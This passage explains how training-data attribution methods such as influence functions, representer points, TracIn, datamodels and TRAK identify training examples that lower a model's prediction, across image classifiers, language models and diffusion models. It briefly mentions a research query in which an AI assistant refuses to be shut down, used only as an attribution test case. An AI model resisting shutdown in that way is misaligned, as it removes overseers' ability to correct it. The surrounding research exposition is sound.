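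With the usual loss, the derivative is the residual $p_{ij} - y_{ij}$, so a representer value is minus the training image's residual times the similarity, divided by a constant. An influence score for the same layer also contains the query's residual and the inverse Hessian. Representer values add up exactly to the model's current total, whereas an influence score estimates the effect of a change. Removing an image would also change the other images' residuals, so its representer value is not the amount by which the total would fall.

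The formula largely determines which classes the inhibitory images come from. The factor $y_{ij} - p_{ij}$ is positive for images with label $j$ and negative for all others. In many networks, including the ResNet-50 classifier that Yeh and colleagues used, the final features are never negative, so the similarities aren't either. Every training image with another label is then inhibitory for class $j$, and no image with label $j$ is. As with the digits, the strongest inhibitory images tend to be those that resemble the query and that the network gives a substantial probability of belonging to class $j$.

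Developers seldom train a network to a stationary point. Yeh and colleagues therefore keep the earlier layers fixed and refit the final layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's probabilities. Those probabilities replace the label $y$ in the formula. The penalised copy tends to be slightly less confident than the original, so most signs should match those from the true labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the copy's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original's.

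### A rhino, some elephants and an antelope

The main experiment used Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs on which the network reached over 90% test accuracy. Yeh and colleagues showed the three most excitatory and three most inhibitory training images for each of two test photographs. For a photograph of three grizzly bears, the excitatory images were similar-looking grizzlies, and the inhibitory images looked like the test photograph but had another animal's label. For a photograph of a rhino, the inhibitory images included elephants and zebras.

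They also ran ordinary influence functions on the final layer. The two methods gave similar results for the grizzlies, but for the rhino they reported that the influence functions "could not recover useful training points". They had developed the competing method themselves and judged the results by looking at the images, with no numerical measure of resemblance for either list.

They measured a numerical failure on CIFAR-10. For over 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images, every training image had an influence of exactly zero, and for roughly 200 more the largest influence lay between $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-28}$. The query's residual probably explains this. It multiplies every influence score, so when a network is almost certain about a query, all the scores shrink towards zero and rounding can make them exactly zero. In a task with two classes, the residual is the same for every training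 image, so it shrinks the scores without changing their order. The zeros are therefore more a numerical problem than a sign that influence functions rank the wrong images. In another CIFAR-10 comparison, the two methods agreed that dogs were helpful and horses harmful.

The network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for the class "antelope" (a caption in the paper has "almost all"). The four images contain antelopes but are labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or elephant. These labels are correct but incomplete, because the dataset allows only one label per image. When the network gave "antelope" some probability on such an image, training treated this as an error and lowered the antelope total for similar images.

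Yeh and colleagues suggest allowing several labels per image or removing the confusing images. They did not report retraining the network after either change, so the explanation remains untested. It is also incomplete, because images labelled "zebra" or "elephant" can lower the antelope total but do not explain why the network chose "deer". The paper also does not report where the four images rank for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. If the four rank just as high there, they count against "antelope" in general, and something else explains why the network misclassified some antelopes and not others.

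The sign of a representer value is also easy to misread when a prediction is wrong, because the value explains a class's total, not the loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* points out that for a misclassified query, excitatory examples correspond to opponents and inhibitory ones to proponents. This applies when the total is that of the predicted class, here "deer". The four images oppose the correct answer, "antelope", so their scores for that answer are negative.

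### Fish and dogs

Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One was a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares images by their distance in pixels. The other was Inception v3, a deep network of which they trained only the top layer. They picked one fish photograph that both models classified correctly and plotted each training image's influence on the prediction against its pixel distance from that photograph.

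For the SVM, influence fell almost to zero as images got farther from the query. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful. This follows from the kernel, which measures the similarity of two images as $\exp(-\gamma\|x - x'\|^2)$. The kernel is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It is never negative, so the label mostly determines the sign of the influence. Koh and Liang describe the kernel as acting like a soft nearest-neighbour rule.

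For Inception, influence was much less correlated with pixel distance than for the SVM. Inception's two most helpful images shared the query's distinctive clownfish look, whereas the SVM's two matched the query only superficially. Both the helpful and the harmful images included fish and dogs. Some of the most helpful were dogs that were very different from the query in the network's features.

A dog training image can support a fish query because the similarity in the formula, $x_q^\top H^{-1} x_m$, can be negative. In the stroke example from the digits, one 4 opposed another because their rescaled similarity was $-0.66$. Suppose the query is now a fish, and the training image is a dog with the same features as that second 4 but a residual of $+0.3$ instead of $-0.3$. The score is $(-0.2)(0.3)(-0.66)$, or about $+0.04$, so the dog supports the fish. Training on the dog makes the model less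 likely to label similar images as fish, but the query differs from the dog in a way that makes their rescaled similarity negative, so the same update makes the model more likely to label the query as a fish.

Opponents are therefore look-alikes from another class only where the rescaled similarity is positive. Where it is negative, the image differs from the query, which makes it a proponent if it comes from the other class and an opponent if it comes from the query's own class. Both happened in the Inception plot. The plot includes more than the few images at the ends of the ranking, but it covers a single query, and Koh and Liang do not report what share of the strongest opponents were fish.

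One training photograph in this task, like the antelope images, contained two animals, a dog and a fish. Inception gave its label a probability of 77%, the lowest for any training image; the next lowest was 90%. The resulting large residual made the photograph unusually influential. Koh and Liang changed its pixels too slightly for a person to notice and retrained the top layer. The retrained model misclassified 16 of 30 test photographs of one dog.

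### AIDE's four groups

Training examples from either class can have positive or negative influence scores. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups the influential examples it presents by the sign of the score and by whether the example's label matches the prediction being explained.

| | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive score | Support | Support by contrast |
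| Negative score | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

The look-alikes from other classes belong in "oppose". The dog photographs that helped Inception recognise a fish belong in "support by contrast", and a 7 that makes another 7 less likely belongs in "oppose by contrast".

The method shows different groups depending on what the user wants to know. It shows the two supporting groups for a correct prediction, "support" and "oppose" for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a wrong one.

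Nematov and colleagues also prove a lemma about when an example strongly opposes a prediction. In a two-class task, if the model gives the query's answer probability $p$, switching to the other answer multiplies every score by $-p/(1-p)$. For example, if the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.8, a training image that scores $-0.05$ for "fish" scores $+0.2$ for "dog". Every opponent of one answer is therefore a proponent of the other, and one ranking is the reverse of the other. With more than two classes, an image can oppose the query's answer and support some alternatives more than others, so one ranking no longer determines the rest.

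AIDE discards examples whose scores are not extreme, then chooses a few from each group, balancing the size of the score, similarity to the query and variety. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs' internal representations. It had a coefficient of 0.8, against 0.2 for the size of the score, although the paper also describes giving influence more weight for images. This selection favors resemblance, so the opponents AIDE displays will tend to look like the query even if the strongest opponents don't. Its pictures are therefore poor evidence of how often opponents resemble the query.

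They can still help find a fault in a model. In one example, the model classified a photograph of a fish as a dog. People appeared in all the supporting images and in all the opposing ones, which came from the fish class. None of the images that supported the prediction by contrast showed people. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the model associated people with dogs, and then found other photographs of fish with people that it had misclassified. They did not report how many photographs of fish with people it classified correctly, and they did not retrain it on more of them.

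In the user study, 33 volunteers saw one correct, one wrong and one ambiguous prediction, each with its groups of examples, and rated how much each group helped them understand the model. The figures below are the percentages who agreed that a group helped, across the kinds of prediction and two levels of expertise.

- For "support", between 80% and 100% agreed.
- For "support by contrast", it was between 66% and 81%.
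- "Oppose" got between 60% and 80%.
- "Oppose by contrast" appeared only for the wrong prediction, where 63% of the more expert volunteers and 66% of the others agreed.

All 33 volunteers believed that contrasting groups had improved their understanding. The study measured only their opinions, not whether they could predict the model's behaviour any better. It also had no comparison method, because Nematov and colleagues worried that participants would guess which method the researchers preferred. The ratings suggest that most people find opponents useful, though less often than supporters.

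### Opponents under TracIn, datamodels and TRAK

The pattern recurs with methods that compute scores in other ways. TracIn adds up products of gradients over copies of the model saved during training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* applied it to the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images, and showed three proponents and three opponents for each of five test images. A church had castles among its opponents, a Boston terrier had French bulldogs, and a wheel had loupes and spotlights. A chameleon's opponents included an agama, another lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit. Broccoli and jackfruit resemble a chameleon in colour and texture at best, though the network's features may well place all three close together.

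The researchers had removed misclassified training images because their losses were high. This probably made the remaining opponents look more like the query.

As with representer values, the formula determines part of this result. For two images with the same label $c$, the product of their residuals is

$$p_q \cdot p_m - p_q(c) - p_m(c) + 1 \;\ge\; \big(1-p_q(c)\big)\big(1-p_m(c)\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

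ResNet-50's final-layer features are never negative, so a final-layer TracIn score between two images of the same class cannot be negative either, apart from noise introduced by compressing the gradients. This explains why the opponents came from other classes. Which other classes they came from is still informative, because the formula would also have allowed a random assortment of objects with large residuals.

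The same paper makes a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, showing five proponents and five opponents of a cat image for each of TracIn, influence functions and representer points. All three methods returned mostly cats as proponents and mostly dogs as opponents. Dogs are one of nine possible opposing classes, so chance would rarely produce lists of mostly dogs. For a random sample of MNIST digits, TracIn's opponents were similar to the query pixel by pixel, but the representer method's were not always similar.

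Datamodels measure the effect of training images by retraining, so the look-alikes at both ends of the ranking cannot be an artifact of a gradient formula. *Datamodels* (2022) trained as many as 300,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each test image, it then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's margin (how strongly the model favours the correct class) from which training images were in its subset. The formula gives each training image a weight, and a negative weight means that models trained with the image tend to be less sure of the correct class.

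For randomly chosen test images, the training images with the most negative weights were generally similar-looking images from other classes. The researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, retrained, and compared the actual change in margin with the change the weights predicted. Some of the removed sets consisted of the images with the most negative weights. Across all sets, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 on CIFAR-10. This is much better evidence for the weights than resemblance alone, because it shows that they track the effect of removing images and retraining.

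However, which images are weighted most strongly depends on the size of the subsets. For one test image, training models on 10% of the data revealed a set of near-duplicates that training on 50% did not. The researchers suggest that smaller subsets bring out the effects of larger groups of examples.

*Datamodels* also contains evidence against the pattern for influence functions, since on the same data the training images with the highest and lowest influence often did not resemble the test image. This conflicts with the lists of dogs for a cat in the TracIn paper, though the two studies used different networks and possibly different approximations of the Hessian.

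TRAK is a method that needs less computation. It approximates the network with a linear model in its gradients, compresses the gradients and averages over several trained models. *TRAK* (2023) shows the highest- and lowest-scoring training examples for two randomly chosen test examples from each of three datasets, two of which, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, consist of images. The vast majority of the lowest-scoring examples came from a different class than the query, and the vast majority of the highest-scoring ones came from the same class. TRAK multiplies the gradients by an inverse matrix, as influence functions do, so the formula allows a same-class image to score negatively.

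The task in the third dataset is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. In one query, the question was about the musical genre of the band Lindisfarne, and the correct label was "yes". In its strongest opponent, the question was about the genre Madonna started out in, and the label was "no".

TRAK's scores also correlate with datamodel weights, but the scores of the other methods tested in *TRAK* do not. Two methods can therefore both find opponents that look like the query and still score the training set as a whole differently.

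### Chosen pictures and counted ones

These findings come from a small number of pictures. Yeh and colleagues showed six opponents in their main comparison, three for each of two test images. The TracIn researchers showed 15 on ImageNet and ten per method on CIFAR-10. Neither paper explains how the test images for these figures were chosen. The TRAK and datamodels researchers chose theirs at random, which removes one source of bias, but TRAK's figure has only four query photographs.

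Even perfect results on so few queries leave room for many exceptions. If the pattern held for only 22% of the queries in a dataset, two randomly chosen queries would both show it about 5% of the time. Five randomly chosen queries would all show it about 5% of the time if it held for 55%. Showing more opponents for the same query helps less than it might seem to, because they share the query's features and residual and are likely to resemble one another.

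The figures also show only a tiny part of the ranking, such as three opponents out of 1.28 million training images. Opponents ranked thousandth or ten-thousandth might look unrelated to the query but matter more in total. Most of the figures lack a control, such as random images from the same opposing class, that would help a reader judge how close a resemblance is. Researchers also tend to prefer the pictures their own method produces. Yeh and colleagues found representer points clearer than influence functions, the TracIn researchers found their own opponents more similar than those of representer points, and Nematov and colleagues preferred AIDE's lists to those of four other methods.

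Nematov and colleagues ran one experiment that relied on counting instead of judgement, although it used text messages. They changed a spam dataset according to three rules, each of which gave most messages of a certain kind one label and about a fifth the other. For one rule, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 of them spam and 22 not spam. When the model classified a new French message as spam, its strongest opponents should have been the French messages labelled "not spam". The other two rules concerned short messages with a question mark and messages with four digits in a row.

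Plain influence functions performed well. Between 74% and 91% of their strongest opponents were messages of the right kind with the minority label. The share was 80% to 90% for AIDE, 48% to 80% for datamodels, 30% to 38% for TracIn, and 10% to 25% for *RelatIF*. *RelatIF* probably did badly because it normalises away the effect of large gradients, and messages that break a rule have large residuals.

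Large residuals may also explain some of the success of plain influence functions. The experiment only used queries that matched one of the rules, so it cannot separate the effect of large residuals from that of resemblance. But TracIn also favours badly fitted examples, and it found less than half as many of the planted opponents as plain influence functions did on the French messages and on those with four digits. Large residuals alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

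## Text and image generators: negative scores without class labels

In the experiments so far, each training item had a label, and the strongest opponents were often items that resembled the query but had a different label. Text and image generators learn mostly from data without class labels, so "different label" needs another meaning. For text, the next word can serve as the label.

### The next word as a label

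At each position in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss on the passage is the sum, over all positions, of the negative log-probability of the token that comes next. A passage of 512 tokens, the length Grosse and colleagues used, therefore works like about 500 small classification examples, where the input is the text so far and the label is the next token. The formula for ten digits still applies, with the vocabulary in place of the ten classes.

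This example applies that formula to invented numbers and is not an experimental finding. The query is "The capital of Australia is" with the answer "Canberra", and each word counts as one token. The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, "Sydney" 0.05 and "often" 0.01, and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other words. A training sentence starts with the same five words and continues "often thought to be Sydney".

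After "is", the query and the training sentence have the same input but different labels. If we use the identity matrix as the Hessian and consider only the final layer, the product of the residuals is about $0.36 - 0.6 - 0.01 = -0.25$. If the sentence had continued with "Canberra", the product would have been about $+0.16$. Training on the word "often" therefore lowers the probability of "Canberra", before the sentence has mentioned any city.

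Any other word in that position would also have lowered it. The first term of the formula is the sum of the squared probabilities, which cannot exceed the largest probability. If the query's answer is the model's top choice, the second term at least cancels the first, so the product is always negative. It can be positive only if the model's top choice is some third word, as with the 4 and the 9 that the classifier misclassified as 7s.

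Most of the sentence's opposition comes from the harmless adverb "often" rather than from "Sydney" four words later. After "often thought to be", a good model already gives "Sydney" a high probability. If that probability is 0.8 and "Canberra" gets 0.05, the product of the residuals is only about $-0.03$, and the context is also less similar to the query's.

A model that only counts words shows the same effect more simply. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" occurs 100 times in the training text and "Canberra" follows 60 times. One more occurrence followed by any other word lowers the share for "Canberra" from 60/100 to 60/101, a change in log-probability of about $-0.01$. One more followed by "Canberra" raises it to 61/101, a change of about $+0.007$. This is the coin model with more than two outcomes. In a neural network, different contexts share parameters, so a sentence that begins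 "Australia's capital city is" and continues with another word also lowers the probability of "Canberra", though by less.

The counting model also suggests that opponents will be weak when the answer is unlikely. If "Canberra" had followed only once in 100 times, a competing continuation would score $-0.01$ and another "Canberra" would score $+0.99$, so a single proponent could outweigh dozens of opponents.

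### Astrobia's first president

Grosse and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They wrote artificial training sentences and computed their influence on the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the completion "Zorald Pfaff". The country and the president are fictional, so the model had to learn a new association.

Rewording a sentence preserved its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the rest of the information. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and removing the name brought it close to zero. The same pattern held for a second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called "gleem".

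A sentence that keeps the description but drops the name usually continues with something else, so the argument above predicts a negative score. Grosse and colleagues describe the scores as near zero, not negative. This still fits the argument, because a model has almost no reason to expect an invented name, and opponents of unlikely answers are weak compared with proponents. A better test would use a real fact that the model already knows and sentences that continue with a different word. Grosse and colleagues report similar patterns for non-fictional versions, but do not say whether any scores were negative.

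Word order also mattered. When the name came before the description, the influence fell considerably, and what remained came from the name alone, since removing the description made no further difference. If this also holds for opponents, "Sydney is often mistaken for the capital of Australia" should do little to lower the probability of "Canberra", because the shared phrase comes too late to predict a competing word.

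They suggest this happens because a network's lower layers begin processing the words it has already read, but it needs its top layers to choose the exact word to predict. An update can therefore change how the model reads "George Washington" without changing how it predicts those words. They add that influence functions measure sensitivity around the final parameters, so a model might still learn to generalise across word orders in ways the scores cannot detect.

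### Adding up a passage

As Grosse and colleagues show, the influence score of a passage is approximately a sum over its tokens and over the network's layers:

$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{t}\sum_{k} u_k^\top M_k^{-1} v_{t,k}.$$

Here $u_k$ is the query's loss gradient for layer $k$, $v_{t,k}$ is the part of the training gradient from token $t$ and layer $k$, and $M_k$ is the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian for that layer.

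The score sums the contributions from all parts of a training passage, so it can be negative even when one part supports the answer. Suppose an encyclopedia passage states that the capital of Australia is Canberra, which contributes $+0.03$ to the score for "Canberra". It later says that many visitors believe the capital of Australia is Sydney, which contributes $-0.05$, and the remaining text contributes $-0.01$. The total is $-0.03$, so the passage ranks as an opponent of an answer that it states correctly.

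These contributions are also invented, but the consequences follow from the score being a sum. Without the sentence about visitors, the passage would score roughly $+0.02$. Long documents have to be split into sequences, so where the split falls can decide whether a passage is a proponent or an opponent. A passage with contributions of $+0.05$ and $-0.05$ would score zero and rank in the middle with millions of unrelated passages, although two of its sentences are directly relevant to the query.

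Each term has a structure similar to that of the digit classifier. Grosse and colleagues computed scores only for the parameters of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. At one token, such a layer's gradient is the product of two vectors: the activations entering the layer, and a signal passed back from the loss that shows how the layer's output should change. With a simplified version of their Hessian approximation and no damping, each pair of a query token and a training token contributes

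$$\big(\mathbf{a}_q^\top \mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{a}_m\big)\,\big(\mathbf{s}_q^\top \mathbf{S}^{-1}\mathbf{s}_m\big),$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the incoming activation, $\mathbf{s}$ is the signal from the loss, and the two matrices correct for how these vectors usually vary. The first factor measures how similar the two contexts look at that layer. The second measures whether the two losses call for the same change, which was the job of the residuals in the classifier. The contribution is negative when the contexts look alike and the losses call for opposite changes.

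### Why the signs of single tokens are hard to read

Grosse and colleagues displayed these contributions as coloured text, with red for positive and teal for negative. Both colours appeared even in the most positively influential passages. The colours helped them locate the part of a passage that mattered, but they warn that the signs of individual tokens are hard to interpret and gave them little insight.

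One reason is that a token's contribution also reflects the text around it. The activations at a token carry information from earlier text, and the signal from the loss carries information from later text. If the network gathers information about a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may be credited with the influence of words before it. The display is also shifted one token early, because the update that teaches the model to predict "George" takes place at the token before it. In "President George Washington", the colour for "George" therefore falls on "President".

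They also tried two measures that erase a single token. One removes the token's contribution to the loss as the word to be predicted. The other sets its embedding (the vector that represents it in the network's input) to zero. In the most influential passage for the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the simple method highlighted the word "of", while the erasure measures highlighted "water" as an input and "hydrogen" as a predicted word.

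The measure for predicted words is more useful for studying competing continuations. To compute it, one moves the model's parameters slightly in the direction that makes the query's answer more likely, then checks how the probability of each word in the training passage changes. A word that becomes less likely has a negative influence. For example, if making "Canberra" more likely in this way makes "often" less likely after "The capital of Australia is", then training on "often" makes "Canberra" less likely. The effect is the same in both directions because the same inverse matrix links the two.

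Grosse and colleagues demonstrate these measures on two passages, one for the water query and one for a query in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. Both passages had high positive scores, so neither shows what an opponent looks like word by word.

### Ten million passages and the half left out

The study covered four language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most experiments, Grosse and colleagues scored at least 10 million unfiltered passages from the pretraining data. They studied only the positively influential ones. Their discussion section does not mention negative ones, and their appendices present the top-ranked passages with summaries by crowdworkers. Ruis and colleagues later examined both the top and the bottom of such rankings for arithmetic questions and code.

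Negative scores do come up when Grosse and colleagues analyze how much of the total influence comes from the top 1% of passages. They count only the positive scores, which they call a very crude measure. Their footnote warns about random scores that cancel out, and an invented example shows how much these could distort the measure.

Suppose 10 million passages have scores of $+0.0001$ or $-0.0001$ at random, and another 1,000 relevant passages score $+0.05$ each. The random scores nearly cancel, typically summing to around $\pm 0.3$, but the positive ones alone add up to about 500, ten times the relevant passages' total of 50. The relevant passages therefore make up only 9% of the positive influence, although they account for almost all of the net change. This is why Grosse and colleagues suspect that their figures understate how concentrated influence is.

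They add that they know of no good way to correct for this. Dividing by the net total instead would not work, because in a fully trained model without a penalty, the scores over the whole training set sum to zero. The net total over a sample of passages could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which passages it contains.

They also studied the distribution of the highest scores. For most queries, the top 500 of more than 5 million scores followed a power law, meaning that very large scores are rare but less rare than under a bell curve. A statistical test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries. They did not fit a power law to the bottom 500, so it remains open whether strong opponents are about as rare as strong proponents.

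One of their accuracy checks probably included negative scores. It compared the scores of randomly chosen training points with the PBRF, the change that influence functions approximate in neural networks, and a random sample will almost always contain both signs. On small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, scores that used the Hessian correlated better with the PBRF than plain products of gradients did. But adding a constant to every score would not change this correlation, so it measures whether the scores and the PBRF rise and fall together, not whether each sign is correct.

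### What a list of opponents would probably look like

No opponents from these searches are shown, but some results for proponents suggest what to expect of them, because the same similarity factor affects both ends of the ranking.

The kind of similarity between a query and its most influential passages changes with model size. For the shutdown query, the 810-million-parameter model's top passages shared short strings such as "continue existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. The 52-billion-parameter model's top passages were about survival and about an AI parting from its crew. Grosse and colleagues also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. English passages that influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. A small model's negatively influential examples should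 therefore share phrases with the query, while a large model's might share only its subject, possibly in another language.

The inverse Hessian appears to matter a lot for finding related text. Grosse and colleagues searched 100,000 passages for the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index". With the inverse Hessian, 36 of the top 50 passages contained a key term from the query. With plain gradient products, only 10 did, and the top passage was about damaged cars. A list of opponents based on plain gradient products could well look unrelated to the query for the same reason.

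The way candidate passages are selected can also make opponents resemble the query. To save computation, Grosse and colleagues sometimes scored only the 10,000 passages that shared the most words with the query, counting rare words more heavily. Opponents from such a set would share words with the query regardless of their gradients. The researchers warn that this filter biases the results, and it would be especially misleading in a study of whether opponents resemble the query.

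### Passages marked as spurious

Some passages that looked irrelevant reached the top of the rankings. Grosse and colleagues noticed that in many of them the influence came from only a few tokens. They measured this with the ratio

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|_2}{\|\mathbf{a}\|_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|},$$

where $a_t$ is the influence of token $t$. The ratio is 1 if a single token carries all the influence, about 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, and about 0.04 if it is spread evenly over 512 tokens. They marked passages with a ratio above 2/3 as spurious, and normally showed the top passage below that limit. They say it remains to be determined whether the very sparse passages come from errors in the algorithm or from genuine influence.

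This rule could cause trouble for negative influence, because a competing continuation may affect a query through a single word. If a long passage relates to the query only where it says "the capital of Australia is often", nearly all of its influence could come from that one position, and the filter would mark a genuine opponent as spurious. If each of the three invented contributions from the encyclopedia passage came from a single token, their ratio would be 0.66, just under the limit.

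Without the filter, the list would probably contain a lot of noise. Crowdworkers judged most of the top passages for seven queries to be relevant, but not all. For a question about where a bullet goes when someone fires it into the sky, the second passage on the 6.4-billion-parameter model's list was an article about Bitcoin, and the worker saw no connection. The bottom of the ranking presumably includes unrelated passages too.

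### What an image can compete with

Image generators don't predict a next word, so the idea of a competing continuation has to be adapted. Most work on attributing generated images concerns diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. During training, the network receives an image mixed with a random amount of noise and estimates that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the real noise.

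The residual is then a list of errors, one for each colour value of each pixel. Writing $\hat\epsilon$ for the estimated noise, $\epsilon$ for the real noise and $J$ for the matrix that describes how the network's output changes with its parameters, the gradient at one noise level is

$$\nabla L = 2J^\top(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon).$$

The score again combines an error with a similarity factor. A training image opposes the query when the network treats the two alike but needs opposite corrections for them. The query is now a finished image, and a diffusion model gives no simple probability for it, so researchers usually measure the loss on it. A negative score means that giving the training image more weight would raise that loss.

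*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* starts from the exact formula for the best possible denoiser on a finite training set. This denoiser estimates the clean image as a weighted average of the training images, where each image's weight is the probability that the noisy input came from it.

The formula implies that training images compete to determine the output. Suppose one pixel of the target should have the value 1, and only two training images, equally plausible, could have produced the noisy input. One has the value 1 at that pixel and the other has 0, so the denoiser outputs 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Adding another copy of the image with value 0 lowers the output to 1/3 and raises the error to 0.44. Adding another copy of the image with value 1 instead raises the output to 2/3 and lowers the error to 0.11. An image that could not plausibly have produced the noisy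 input has a weight near zero, so adding it has almost no effect.

In this idealised model, the opponents are images that look like the target under noise but differ from it in the details. With little noise, only near-duplicates are opponents, but with heavy noise almost any training image could have produced the input, so unrelated images become opponents too. Real diffusion models may behave differently, because trained networks also produce new images, while this ideal denoiser can only reproduce its training images.

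### The opponents researchers have shown

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* shows five proponents and three opponents for each of several target images, which are small photographs of objects or photographs of celebrities' faces. It compares three methods, including its own, NDA. NDA compares small patches of the target with patches of each training image and needs no access to the model. The researchers report that NDA's proponents look more like the target, and its opponents less like it, than those of the CLIP method, which measures the similarity of whole images with a separate pretrained network.

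NDA's scores are sums of non-negative weights like those in the ideal denoiser, so its "opponents" are the images with the lowest scores, whose patches match the target least. The lowest-ranked images under CLIP are likewise the least similar ones. Neither list shows which images would make the target less likely, so these results don't contradict the pattern in classifiers, where opponents resembled the query.

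The third method, D-TRAK, can give negative scores. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, which adapts TRAK to diffusion models. They started with the obvious choice, the gradient of the training loss, then found by accident that the gradients of other functions worked better, although they had no theoretical justification for using them.

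One of these functions is the squared size of the noise estimate, $\|\hat\epsilon\|^2$, which leaves out the real noise. On 5,000 photographs of cars and horses, using it raised the linear datamodeling score from 0.22 to 0.32 for held-out images and from 0.15 to 0.24 for generated ones. Zheng and colleagues say they cannot satisfactorily explain why.

The change also affects what a negative score means. The gradient of $\|\hat\epsilon\|^2$ is $2J^\top\hat\epsilon$, which contains the network's estimate but not its error. The score therefore compares how the network responds to the two images, not the corrections they need. D-TRAK's scores may predict the results of retraining better, but opposite errors on similar images no longer explain why some of those scores are negative.

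The figures for the same car and horse photographs in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* show that the sign matters little for the linear datamodeling score.

| Method | What its lowest scores mark | Held-out images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (cosine) | Least similar images | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| NDA | Images with the least similar patches | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| TRAK | Images whose gradients oppose the target's, after rescaling | 0.11 | 0.06 |
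| D-TRAK | As for TRAK, but without the network's error | 0.27 | 0.19 |

NDA, which cannot give a negative score, does much better than TRAK and nearly as well as D-TRAK. It can do so because every random subset in the test contains half of the training images, so adding the same constant to every image's score raises each subset's total equally and leaves the ranking of the subsets unchanged. The test therefore measures how well a method orders the images, not whether it puts zero in the right place. NDA's good result is evidence that similar patches matter, but it doesn't show that the lowest-ranked images are opponents.

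The researchers also tested the methods by removing the 1,000 training images with the highest scores for each of 60 generated images, training a new model and generating the image again from the same random seed. On the car and horse photographs, the median distance between the old and new images was 8.43 for NDA, 7.68 for D-TRAK and 6.68 for CLIP. Zheng and colleagues used the same kind of test, also with the highest-ranked images. To test opponents, one would remove the lowest-ranked images and check whether the loss on the target falls.

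## Arithmetic questions and code: documents ranked high on both sides

Grosse and colleagues studied only the positive half of their rankings. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to two other language models and examined both ends of the rankings. They wanted to know whether models solve simple maths problems by retrieving worked answers from their training data or by applying a learned method. They also found that computer code is unusually common among the documents with the most positive influence on the models' mathematical answers and among those with the most negative influence.

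### Two models and five million documents

The models are two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues sampled six documents from every pretraining batch, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, with roughly the same mix of sources as the full data.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 reasoning questions. Twenty of the reasoning questions, the same for both models, asked for the slope of the line through two points. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 - 4) * 7 for the smaller model and linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. Each model also answered 20 control questions that resembled the others but contained their own answers, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the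 line?"

The query is the model's whole written answer, including the working. Long answers tend to have larger scores because they have more text whose probability can change, so Ruis and colleagues divided every score by the information content of the answer, $-\log p$, measured in nats. An answer with a probability of 0.05 contains about 3 nats, so a document that scores $-0.03$ for it gets $-0.01$ per nat. The division makes scores comparable across queries without changing their signs or the order of the documents for a given query.

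The answers and their gradients came from instruction-tuned models, but the document gradients and the Hessian came from the same models before that tuning. The scores therefore cover only pretraining data and, as in Grosse and colleagues' study, only the MLP parameters.

### How much code there is at each end

Ruis and colleagues took the top and bottom $k$ documents of each ranking, for five values of $k$ from 50 to 500,000, and counted where the documents came from. They divided each source's share of those documents by its share of the training data. A factor of 1 means the source is as common as it would be in a random draw.

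For reasoning questions, the most overrepresented source among the 50 most positive documents was StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions. Its share of those documents was 50 times its share of the training data for the smaller model and 62 times for the larger. For a source called "Math & Trivia", the factors were 24 and 21. If StackExchange made up 1% of the training data, a factor of 62 would mean that 31 of the top 50 documents came from it. Its real share can be at most about 1.6%, because above that, the factor would be below 62 even if all 50 documents came from StackExchange.

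Other code sources were overrepresented by a smaller factor, about 2, and further from the extremes of the ranking, at values of $k$ between 5,000 and 50,000. All the factors move towards 1 as $k$ grows. This is partly automatic, because the largest cut-off includes a tenth of the sample, so no factor there can exceed 10.

For factual questions, Math & Trivia again ranked high, with factors of 27 and 16 in the top 50, and Wikipedia had factors of 5 and 6. Code was about half as common as in a random draw, whereas for reasoning it reached a factor of 2 at the same cut-offs.

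These figures describe the positive end. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) plot the factors for the negative end and call the patterns "almost identical". A web post about their study gives rough numbers for both ends. For reasoning questions, StackExchange appears at more than ten times its expected share in both the top and the bottom portions, and the other code sources and a source of scientific papers appear at two or more times theirs. For factual questions, all of these sources fall below their expected share at both ends.

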